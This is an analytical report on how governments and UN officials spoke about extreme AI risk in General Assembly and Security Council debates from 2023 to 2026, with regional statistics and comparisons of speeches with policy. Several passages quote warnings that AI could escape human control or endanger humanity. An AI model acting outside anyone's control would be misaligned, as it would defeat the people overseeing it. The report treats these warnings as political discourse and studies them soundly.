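Britain's warning in 2023 helped promote the AI Safety Summit that its government was to host in November. Dowden said the summit would look for a common understanding of the "most extreme risks". It is hard to tell how much of his alarm came from conviction and how much from the need to attract governments to the summit, but he could have invited them to discuss AI safety without mentioning extinction.

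Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Just Security's review of what leaders said about AI that September does not mention Britain. That could simply mean that the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, said nothing striking about it.

By 2025 Britain's emphasis had changed. According to Digital Watch, the British speaker called AI the most powerful new lever for social progress and better standards of life. Britain wanted AI to be a "bridge-builder across continents", and described its partnerships with African countries. Of the six points about AI that Digital Watch attributes to Britain, three are about opportunities, one is about international cooperation, and two are about misuse by criminals and repressive governments. None is about extinction or loss of control. Digital Watch recorded the British warning of extinction in 2023, so it would probably have noticed another one.

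In two years Britain had moved from warning that machines could escape control to warning that hostile people could misuse them, while putting more weight on the benefits. The change of party is an obvious explanation, but the government may also have tailored its message to different audiences. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, had asked for formal measures on military AI in the Security Council a day before that speech.

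In 2026 the strongest British language again came from the Security Council. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that AI executives were warning that preventing a global disaster could not be left to them, and that "they are right", according to Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). If he had said this in the general debate, it would have counted as a broad warning from Britain. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also came to New York that week and joined a round table with businesses and investors, alongside his AI minister, before the Assembly.

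### António Guterres

The counts exclude Guterres, but he warned about AI more consistently than any government did. According to UNRIC, he told the Assembly in 2017 that AI had "spectacular" potential and could have dramatic effects on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". In 2023 he said that generative AI "may also lead us across a Rubicon", past a point of no return, and into more danger than people could control. Balakrishnan quoted the line with approval a few days later.

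Guterres introduced the Rubicon passage as a warning about a threat to human rights, although it sounds like a warning that machines will escape control. He immediately added that many of the dangers had already arrived, such as inequality, hate speech and online surveillance. He also pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as one possible model for a new AI body.

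In 2024 he went further and named "two existential threats", the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI. He then described a society changed beyond recognition, with AI altering work, education, culture and politics. According to Digital Watch, he also feared that a few companies had too much power, and that the world could split into separate internets and economies. People would survive these changes, so he seems to have used "existential" for anything that could remake the world, which is much broader than a risk of extinction.

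Guterres's language came closer to describing a loss of control in 2026. In July he told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI was advancing at "runaway speed", according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). On 16 September, six days before the general debate, he told reporters that the world faced three existential threats, "runaway artificial intelligence, the climate crisis, and the intolerable deepening of inequalities". The quotation comes from *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, which took "runaway" to mean a loss of control. That is the natural reading, though he could have meant that AI was developing too fast for governments to keep up.

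He was more careful in the debate itself. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that he compared managing AI to managing nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and prevent catastrophe. He said AI demanded "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". He asked for "responsible pacing", meaning that governments and companies should manage the speed of development. He also asked the leading countries to share information about safety risks and cooperate on testing.

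Under the rule used for governments, Guterres's speeches in 2023, 2024 and 2025 would each count as a broad warning. In 2025 he spoke of tools of "mass destruction". His 2026 speech would be a doubtful case, because his phrase about runaway AI came from the press briefing. Counting him would raise the number of broad warnings from four to five in 2023, from zero to one in 2024 and from two to three in 2025.

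## Which regions and kinds of government raised extreme risk?

Six governments warned at least once between 2023 and 2026 that AI could end or endanger humanity. Three are in the Western European and Others group, and none is in the African group. Most are rich and most are small. But one missed speech could change several of these patterns, and the sources cover Western speeches much better than African ones.

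### Warnings by regional group

For elections, the UN counts the United States in the Western European and Others group, although it is formally only an observer there. The "others" are mainly Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Israel. The table shows the share of each group's members that raised extreme risk, counting each government once. The number of members is close to the number of speeches, since nearly every member state speaks.

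| Regional group | Members | Mentioned AI in 2023 | Of those, AI passage transcribed | Warned, 2023 to 2026 | Share of members that warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 14 (48%) | 10 | 3: Israel, Monaco, United Kingdom | 10.3% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 6 (26%) | 1 | 1: North Macedonia | 4.3% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 8 (24%) | 5 | 1: Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 3.0% |
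| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 (19%) | 5 | 1: Singapore | 1.9% |
| African | 54 | 7 (13%) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All member states | 193 | 45 (23%) | 23 | 6 | 3.1% |

The European Union and the Holy See also mentioned AI in 2023, which brings the total to 47, but they are not member states.

Much of the gap in warnings probably arose because some governments mentioned AI more often than others. In 2023, almost half of Western governments mentioned it, compared with about one in eight African governments. Both dismissive mentions also came from Western governments, Malta in 2023 and the United States in 2026. Western governments may therefore have been more familiar with the idea of AI catastrophe, whether or not they believed it.

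Israel is in the Western group because Arab states kept it out of the Asian one. Sorting countries by geography would leave two warnings among 28 Western governments and two among 55 in Asia and the Pacific.

### A test by hand

Fisher's exact test checks whether a difference between two small groups could easily be due to chance. Here it compares the Western group, where three of 29 governments warned, with the African group, where none of 54 did.

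Together the two groups have 83 governments, three of which warned. If region made no difference, those three would be a random draw from the 83, and the chance that all three would be Western is:

29/83 × 28/82 × 27/81 = 0.040

The draw could also have produced two Western governments and one African (probability 0.239), one Western and two African (0.452), or three African (0.270). The test adds the probability of the actual result to that of any result that is no more likely. All the alternatives are more likely, so the p-value is 0.040. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 statistically significant, so someone could report that Western governments were significantly more likely to warn. Small changes to the count give very different answers:

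| What changes | Western | African | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 29 | 0 of 54 | 0.04 |
| Monaco drops out, because Prince Albert may have used "existential" loosely | 2 of 29 | 0 of 54 | 0.12 |
| One African warning turns up in the records | 3 of 29 | 1 of 54 | 0.12 |
| Only delegations that mentioned AI in 2023 count | 3 of 14 | 0 of 7 | 0.52 |
| Doubtful cases count as warnings | 6 of 29 | 0 of 54 | 0.001 |

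The choice of groups is also a problem. Five groups make ten pairs, and this pair has the widest gap, so a result with a 4% probability is much less surprising.

The last row, however, adds the doubtful cases of Iceland, the United States (for Joe Biden's 2023 speech) and Finland, and shows a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a doubtful phrase could be listed only if somebody recorded it, and transcripts exist for ten of the 14 Western speakers who raised AI in 2023 but only two of the seven African ones, Somalia and Ethiopia. Counting the doubtful cases, five of the 14 Western delegations that raised AI that year also raised extreme risk, compared with none of the seven African ones (p = 0.12).

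Western governments therefore probably used alarming language about AI more often, mainly because they talked about AI more. It is unknown whether African leaders who raise AI are less likely to warn of catastrophe. If the seven African speakers had been as likely to warn as Western speakers, there would still have been an 18% chance that none of them did.

### What each region talked about in 2023

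The UN's communications department also broke down its analysis of 178 speeches from 2023 by region. AI was prominent in only one of the five regions, according to UN Geneva.

| Region | Most prominent subject | Other prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Africa itself | Climate, development, security |
| Asia and the Pacific | Cooperation and multilateralism | Reform of international institutions |
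| Latin America and the Caribbean | Climate | Development, peace |
| Eastern Europe | The war in Ukraine | Karabakh |
| Western Europe and other states | Climate and peace | Human rights, AI, the war in Ukraine |

This fits the count of AI mentions, where the Western group is also far ahead. But the department presented its results as word clouds, which show how often speakers used a word, and one speech can skew those counts in a group of 29. Britain's Oliver Dowden used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" about 30 times in 2023. The nine other Western speakers with transcribed passages used the terms about 33 times in total. Without Dowden, AI might not have been among the region's main subjects.

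The World Economic Forum's *These are world leaders' top 3 concerns*, which also describes this analysis, attributes the interest in AI to "Europe and the rest of the world". That seems to misread the group's name. The "other states" in that name are a handful of mostly rich countries, so the analysis does not show that AI was a leading concern worldwide.

Speakers from the other regions raised AI, but it was not among their most common subjects. In Eastern Europe, for example, six of 23 governments mentioned it in 2023, including Ukraine, which was at war.

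### Wealth, type of government and size

The next table sorts the same six governments in four other ways. The income groups are the World Bank's at the time of the 2023 debate, when Venezuela had no classification. The division into democracies and autocracies is V-Dem's for 2023. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates political systems, covers some territories that are not UN members but omits very small states such as Monaco and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The ranking of AI strength is Stanford University's for 2023, based on research, investment and other measures. Its top ten were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea, Germany, Japan and Singapore.

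| Kind of government | Warned | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 4: Israel, Monaco, Singapore, United Kingdom | 60 | 6.7% |
| Upper-middle income | 2: North Macedonia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 52 | 3.8% |
| Lower-middle or low income | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| Democracy (V-Dem) | 3: Israel, North Macedonia, United Kingdom | 91 | 3.3% |
| Autocracy (V-Dem) | 1: Singapore | 88 | 1.1% |
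| Under 10 million people | 5: all except the United Kingdom | about 100 | 5% |
| 10 million people or more | 1: United Kingdom | about 93 | 1% |
| Top ten in AI | 2: Singapore, United Kingdom | 10 | 20% |
| Outside the top ten in AI | 4: Israel, Monaco, North Macedonia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 183 | 2.2% |

The pattern by wealth is fairly clear, since no government in the poorer 80 countries gave a warning. The closest was probably Somalia's remark about "terrifying" threats in 2023. But wealth overlaps heavily with region, as most countries in the Western group are high-income and most African states are not. Six cases are too few to tell which matters more.

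The difference between democracies and autocracies is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.62). Singapore is the only autocracy on the list. V-Dem classes it as one because it holds elections without fair competition. Nicaragua, a doubtful case, would be another if it were included.

Small countries appear more often than expected, but about half of UN members have fewer than 10 million people, so six governments chosen at random would include at least five small ones about 11% of the time. The small countries also have little in common. Monaco has about 39,000 people, many of them very rich, while North Macedonia has about 1.8 million and is one of the poorer countries in Europe.

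### Presidents and ministers

The speaker's rank doesn't seem to have mattered in 2023. Digital Watch listed 36 speakers from member states who raised AI, along with their posts. Of these, 22 were heads of state or government, and two of them (9%) warned of catastrophe: Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel and Prince Albert. The other 14 were deputies, ministers and an ambassador, and two of them (14%) also warned of it: Dowden, a deputy prime minister, and Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan.

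Ralph Gonsalves, who spoke for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2025, was a prime minister. Both speakers who dismissed the idea of AI catastrophe, Robert Abela and Donald Trump, led their governments. Canada's Bob Rae is the only ambassador on this list, so it can't show whether ambassadors are less willing than politicians to use dramatic phrases.

Speakers' rank could distort the 2026 count more. The leaders of China, India, Germany and South Africa stayed away that year, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Three of those four countries are in the top ten for AI. Ministers usually speak late in the week, so a count based on press coverage is more likely to miss their warnings.

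### Do countries with AI companies worry more?

Governments with a large AI industry have more contact with people who build the technology, so they might hear more about its dangers. Britain fits this idea well. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Dowden told the Assembly that the government's AI taskforce included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, two researchers who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Singapore is in the top ten, and Israel is outside it but has many AI start-ups. The difference between the top ten and everyone else has a p-value of about 0.03, but this result has the same weaknesses as the regional one.

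However, eight of the top ten gave no clear warning in any of the four debates. Trump mocked the idea of extreme risk from AI, and The Straits Times reports that he has called AI risks a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". China told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", according to Cyprus Mail, but that September its vice-president's remarks on AI to the Assembly covered only who should write the rules. In 2026, France wanted AI audits but also a place in the race to build the most advanced systems.

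A large industry also gives a government a reason to say less about catastrophe. Companies bring in investment and tax revenue, and ministers don't want to scare them away or fall behind a rival country. Boston 25 News reported that other countries in the 2026 debate did not want the race between the United States and China to leave them behind.

Israel's speeches are also evidence against the idea. Netanyahu warned in 2023 that machines might come to control humans. In 2025, the only remark on AI that Digital Watch Observatory recorded from Israel was an offer of Israeli technology to Arab and Muslim leaders who cooperated with Israel. The country still had an AI industry then. Netanyahu probably had more pressing subjects in 2025, including the war in Gaza and many governments' accusations of genocide against Israel.

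Monaco, North Macedonia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have no sizable AI industry. They are probably best described as exposed, since they would have to live with whatever AI larger countries built.

### Do summit hosts advertise their summits?

Britain's 2023 warning helped promote its own AI Safety Summit. Three other countries have since hosted or co-hosted meetings in the series: South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. None of them is known to have warned of catastrophe in the debate before its summit, though the evidence for France in 2024 is poor.

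Some governments have also promoted their AI plans by speaking of rules or cooperation, without warning of catastrophe. South Korea publicized its Global AI Forum, Spain offered to host an agency, and Italy said in 2023 that it would put the ethics of algorithms on the agenda when it chaired the G7.

The summit explains one speech fairly well and the other five hardly at all. The year may matter more, since four of the six governments warned in 2023, a few months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, though 2023 also has the best transcripts.

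### Do poorer countries have other priorities?

Governments that face debt and drought might leave AI out of a short speech, or raise it only as a means of development.

Baturo and colleagues found that a country's circumstances do affect what it says in the general debate. In their study of development talk from 1970 to 2016, they used a structural topic model, a type of topic model that also estimates how the share of a speech on each topic varies with facts about the country. They tried models with between three and 50 topics and chose one with 16, because its topics were both coherent and distinct from one another. Two of the 16 were mainly about development:

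- **Economic development** covered trade, growth, debt and industry.
- **Sustainable development** covered climate, education, health and women's rights.

The researchers then compared how much each country talked about economic development and sustainable development with its income per person, population, aid receipts, level of democracy, region, and whether it had a civil conflict. Talk of economic development hardly varied with any of these except region, while talk of sustainable development varied a lot. Among developing nations, the poorest gave sustainable development the most attention. Its share fell as income rose to about $30,000 per person, then began to rise again. Countries in civil conflict spoke about it less, probably because they spent their time on the conflict. States in South Asia and in East Asia and the Pacific discussed it most, and North American states discussed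 it least.

These associations don't prove cause, and the researchers said the ups and downs needed more study. The data also stop six years before ChatGPT's release. Still, the results make it plausible that poverty or war would lead leaders to leave AI out of their speeches.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly in 2023 that few people were focusing on AI because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen". International Intrigue's *The 4 spiciest themes at UNGA 2025* (2025) named mounting debt as a common theme among developing countries that year, from Ghana to Barbados.

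Lack of time was a weaker explanation by 2026, when 128 delegations raised AI. Poorer countries were talking about AI by then, but often about a different danger. The Straits Times reported that Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said badly governed AI could deepen inequality, expose critical systems, cost jobs and leave developing countries dependent on technology and rules from elsewhere. Each of those could happen even if scientists kept AI fully under control.

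Poorer governments also hear a lot about AI's benefits. The Straits Times cites a World Bank claim that AI could bring developing countries a century of development in a decade if they act quickly, and an International Monetary Fund estimate that it could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. A finance minister who believes those figures will worry more about missing out.

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and North Macedonia also warned of extreme risk, though both are upper-middle-income countries rather than rich ones. Costa Rica came close in 2025, when it named AI governance as one of the world's three great challenges, alongside nuclear weapons and the environmental crisis, according to Digital Watch Observatory. It isn't in the count because it did not say that AI threatened humanity.

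### Do small islands save their warnings for the sea?

Small island states have spoken for decades about their own survival, because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. The United Nations calendar for the 2026 debate included a high-level meeting on 24 September on the "existential threats posed by sea level rise". A Pacific prime minister who speaks in the debate once a year may well choose to warn of extinction from rising seas rather than from AI.

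Baturo and colleagues found that the countries with the smallest populations gave more attention to development, particularly sustainable development, and attributed this to small island states. The 2025 debate is consistent with this finding. In Digital Watch Observatory's report on the fourth day, Tuvalu wanted technology transfers and better access to maritime data, and Antigua and Barbuda wanted satellite data to protect the sea. Samoa mentioned AI, but as a tool for moving to clean energy.

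Small island states have warned of AI catastrophe at least as often as other countries. The UN lists 37 of its members as small island developing states, and two of them (5.4%) gave a warning, compared with four of the other 156 members (2.6%). One of the two was Singapore, which is on the list although it is one of the richest countries in the world. Without it, the figure is one in 36 (2.8%), close to the average for all members.

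The remaining case is Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean country of roughly 100,000 people that is highly exposed to hurricanes. In 2023, Gonsalves mentioned AI alongside climate change as a human-made disaster, and two years later he asked whether humanity would control AI. His concern about AI seems to have grown out of his concern about the climate. He had spent years telling larger countries that their emissions could destroy his own, which may have made it easier for him to believe that their AI could too.

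## Do speeches about AI risk match what governments do?

Speeches about AI risk only loosely match what governments do. In September 2025 a Russian ambassador told the UN Security Council that a race to build AI could threaten humanity's existence. Three days later Russia's foreign minister did not mention AI in his general debate speech. Britain warned of extinction from AI in 2023 and soon hosted a summit on AI safety, but in February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

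### Speeches and votes

Baturo and colleagues argued that speeches are freer from outside pressure than votes, but they did not compare the two. They suggested that other researchers make the comparison to find out whether governments express different preferences to different audiences.

Baturo and colleagues tested general debate speeches against what governments did on a different issue. In the early 2000s, the United States pressed other countries to promise never to hand over American citizens to the International Criminal Court, and many agreed while many refused. The researchers took an existing statistical model of which countries had signed and added estimates of each country's position based on its speeches. The estimates came from correspondence analysis, which places countries along several scales according to which words they use more or less often than chance would predict.

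The researchers chose the number of scales by leaving out one country at a time, checking how well the model predicted whether it had signed, and averaging the errors. Three scales worked best. The third was statistically significant, and its most important words suggest that countries more worried about security and terrorism were more likely to sign. The speeches therefore gave some information about what governments did, but the researchers called this an illustration and said the explanation needed more analysis. Many speeches also discuss security and terrorism at length, whereas a warning about AI is often a single sentence.

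Sometimes a speech matches policy because it is part of carrying the policy out. Baturo and colleagues cite the American speech of 2002, which set out the case for war in Iraq six months before the invasion. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, wrote to George W. Bush that the speech "puts us on exactly the right strategy to get the job done".

### What Russia said in the Security Council

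The Security Council, whose 15 members are responsible for international peace and security, discussed AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. The last two meetings took place in the same week as the general debate, so readers can compare what governments said in the Council and the debate.

Russia's language about the danger changed a lot in two years. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat far-fetched" (*Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*). He told the Council that he had put the question to an AI system and that it agreed with him. By his account, it replied that AI could pose "a certain threat" and listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

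In September 2025 Russia's representative warned that racing to outpace rivals with a technology nobody fully understands could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, names him as the speaker and puts the warning in its headline. The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, omits the warning and includes only Russia's points about economic growth, jobs and inequality.

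Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, spoke for about 19 minutes in the general debate on 27 September. He covered Gaza, Iran, Ukraine, NATO, nuclear arms and UN reform but did not mention AI, according to the full transcript in Rev's *Sergey Lavrov Speaks to U.N. General Assembly*. In 2024 he had mentioned it, but only to complain that the West was setting the legal rules for AI in small groups that bypassed the UN.

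That complaint is a better guide to Russian policy than either the warning or the silence. In 2023 Polyanskiy opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. In 2025 he objected to the Council discussing AI because he doubted that it was within the Council's mandate and thought Western states had too many of the 15 seats. He also criticised the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France for leaving out most countries. In 2026 another Russian deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭 2026).

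Russia went from doubting the danger to calling it existential, but it hardly changed its position on who should make the rules. The warning may have helped that position, because Russia is not among the leading countries in AI and would gain if they slowed down.

### Why a meeting on AI draws out more warnings

Other governments also spoke differently in the Council and in the general debate.

| Government | Security Council, 24 September 2025 | General debate, same week |
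|---|---|---|
| Russia | An AI race could be an existential risk | No mention of AI |
| South Korea | AI could grow into a predator "that devours us", or become a beloved companion | AI could bring a "dystopia" of polarisation and inequality |
| United States | Fixation on "so-called existential risk" is a danger to progress | AI could help enforce the ban on biological weapons |
| United Kingdom | Superintelligence is "on the horizon", and hostile groups could more easily get new chemical and biological weapons | AI is a lever for social progress, but repressive governments misuse it |
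| China | An AI arms race or misuse "may lead to disasters" | Countries should set up a World AI Cooperation Organization |

Russia's remark would count as at least a broad warning, and the American one as a dismissive mention, under the rule used for the general debate. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, probably gave a broad warning too. He said that if AI did bring about humanity's downfall, as many experts warn, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on global rules. President Nataša Pirc Musar of Slovenia agreed with Guterres that AI was both an existential threat and one of the greatest opportunities of the age. The three-hour meeting therefore had three broad warnings and one dismissal, compared with two known warnings and no known dismissals in the whole 2025 general debate.

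Leaders say more about AI at meetings on AI than in the general debate mainly because the subject is already set. In polls, few people name a given problem when asked what worries them most, but many say they are worried when asked about it directly. The general debate is like the open question, since leaders choose what to raise. United Nations transcripts show that in the 2025 debate the king of Spain mentioned AI in only one sentence, which also covered health. The next day Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, spoke at a UN meeting on AI governance. According to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, he said that AI was unstoppable but "cannot be ungovernable", warned that many jobs would disappear, and announced three million euros of funding.

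The Council also hears from experts before governments speak. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio told its members that AI could one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". In 2026 he warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. With the executives in the room, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that they were right.

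The Council's job also encourages alarming language, because a government that wants it to discuss AI has to describe AI as a threat to peace. France, which called the 2026 meeting, argued that AI was making dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the start of the atomic age and to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew it serves, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. In the general debate, President Emmanuel Macron had talked about audits and computing power.

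In September 2025, the General Assembly held a meeting on AI governance one day after the Security Council's. The Arms Control Association found that the Assembly's meeting left out military AI and dealt with economic growth, medicines, energy, misinformation and human rights.

Adding the Security Council's warnings to those from the general debate would give misleading totals. The Council hears only its 15 members and any others that ask to take part, so the two counts have different denominators. The total would also depend on whether someone had called a Council meeting on AI that year. A rise from one year to the next could simply mean that a country interested in AI, such as France or South Korea, held the Council's presidency in September.

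### Britain from 2023 to 2025

Britain's policy matched its warning fairly well at first. About six weeks after Oliver Dowden's speech, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most advanced AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test such systems. But the speech could hardly have helped anyone forecast the summit, because the government had already announced it.

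Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 would have been much harder to forecast. About 60 countries supported it, and a reader of the 2023 speech would probably have expected Britain to do the same. The United States also refused. But the declaration was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The new Labour government may have cared less about international agreements on AI, or it may have wanted one with a stronger focus on security.

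Britain's institutions for AI risk changed less than its speeches did. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told the Council in September 2025 that the testing institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had more dedicated researchers than any other in the world. Britain also still ran the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. So the lack of a known extinction warning in Britain's general debate speech that week doesn't mean the government had stopped working on the risk. A year later, Miliband said AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

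### The United States and China in 2026

In his 2026 general debate speech, Donald Trump joked about people who fear AI and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the same position in the Council the next day. According to 尚 and 谭, he said that AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause it, and that bodies like the Council should share good practice and leave regulation to each country.

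The next day, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House, with AI on the agenda. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The two governments then agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents, a deal the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow.

The speech and the agreement don't strictly contradict each other, because Trump had rejected global control of AI, and a channel between two governments leaves both free to do as they like. Kratsios had also said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which leaves room for dialogue. Still, a government would have little reason to set up such a channel unless it thought serious incidents could happen. Anyone who took Trump's dismissive remark as his policy would not have expected him to work with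 his main rival on AI risk. He may have meant the remark for his supporters at home.

The agreement isn't evidence that Trump privately fears extinction either. An incident channel would be useful for handling cyberattacks by AI agents, several of which had happened that summer.

### Votes on the scientific panel

The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and its yearly dialogue on AI governance on 26 August 2025 without a vote. It often adopts resolutions this way, which limits what researchers can learn from voting records, because they cannot tell enthusiastic governments from those that merely did not object.

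The Assembly did vote in February 2026, when it appointed the panel's 40 members. Press reports gave the result as 117 in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), so 72 members did not vote.

The American vote was predictable from the Council meeting of September 2025, where Kratsios said that his government would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to control AI. It was much harder to predict from Trump's speech in the general debate that week, in which he wanted to use AI to enforce an international ban. Ukraine's abstention is more surprising, since Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in the 2025 debate that global rules on AI in weapons were urgent. But the vote was on a list of 40 people, and a government can object to a name on the list without objecting to the panel.

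Counting speeches would also have greatly underestimated support for the panel, since only eight delegations are known to have welcomed it or the dialogue in the 2025 general debate. The same is true of autonomous weapons, where votes for a resolution far outnumbered speeches.

### What a count of speeches is good for

Counting general debate speeches is most useful for tracking attention, because nearly the same governments speak every September and each decides whether to mention AI. The jump in AI mentions since 2023 almost certainly means that more governments now consider AI important. Counting warnings can similarly show whether it is becoming normal for leaders to talk about AI catastrophe.

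Britain and Russia changed their language about the danger of AI while their policies stayed much the same, and the United States mocked the danger and still signed an agreement about it. A government's General Assembly speeches are therefore a worse guide to how it will act on AI than its past votes, the agreements it has signed and what its officials say at AI meetings.

Speeches might still help predict what governments do. Baturo and colleagues suggested comparing them with treaties and laws as well as votes. The six governments that warned of catastrophe are too few for such a test. Once someone publishes the names of the 128 delegations that mentioned AI in 2026, there would be enough to check whether governments that raise the subject are more likely to support UN resolutions on it.
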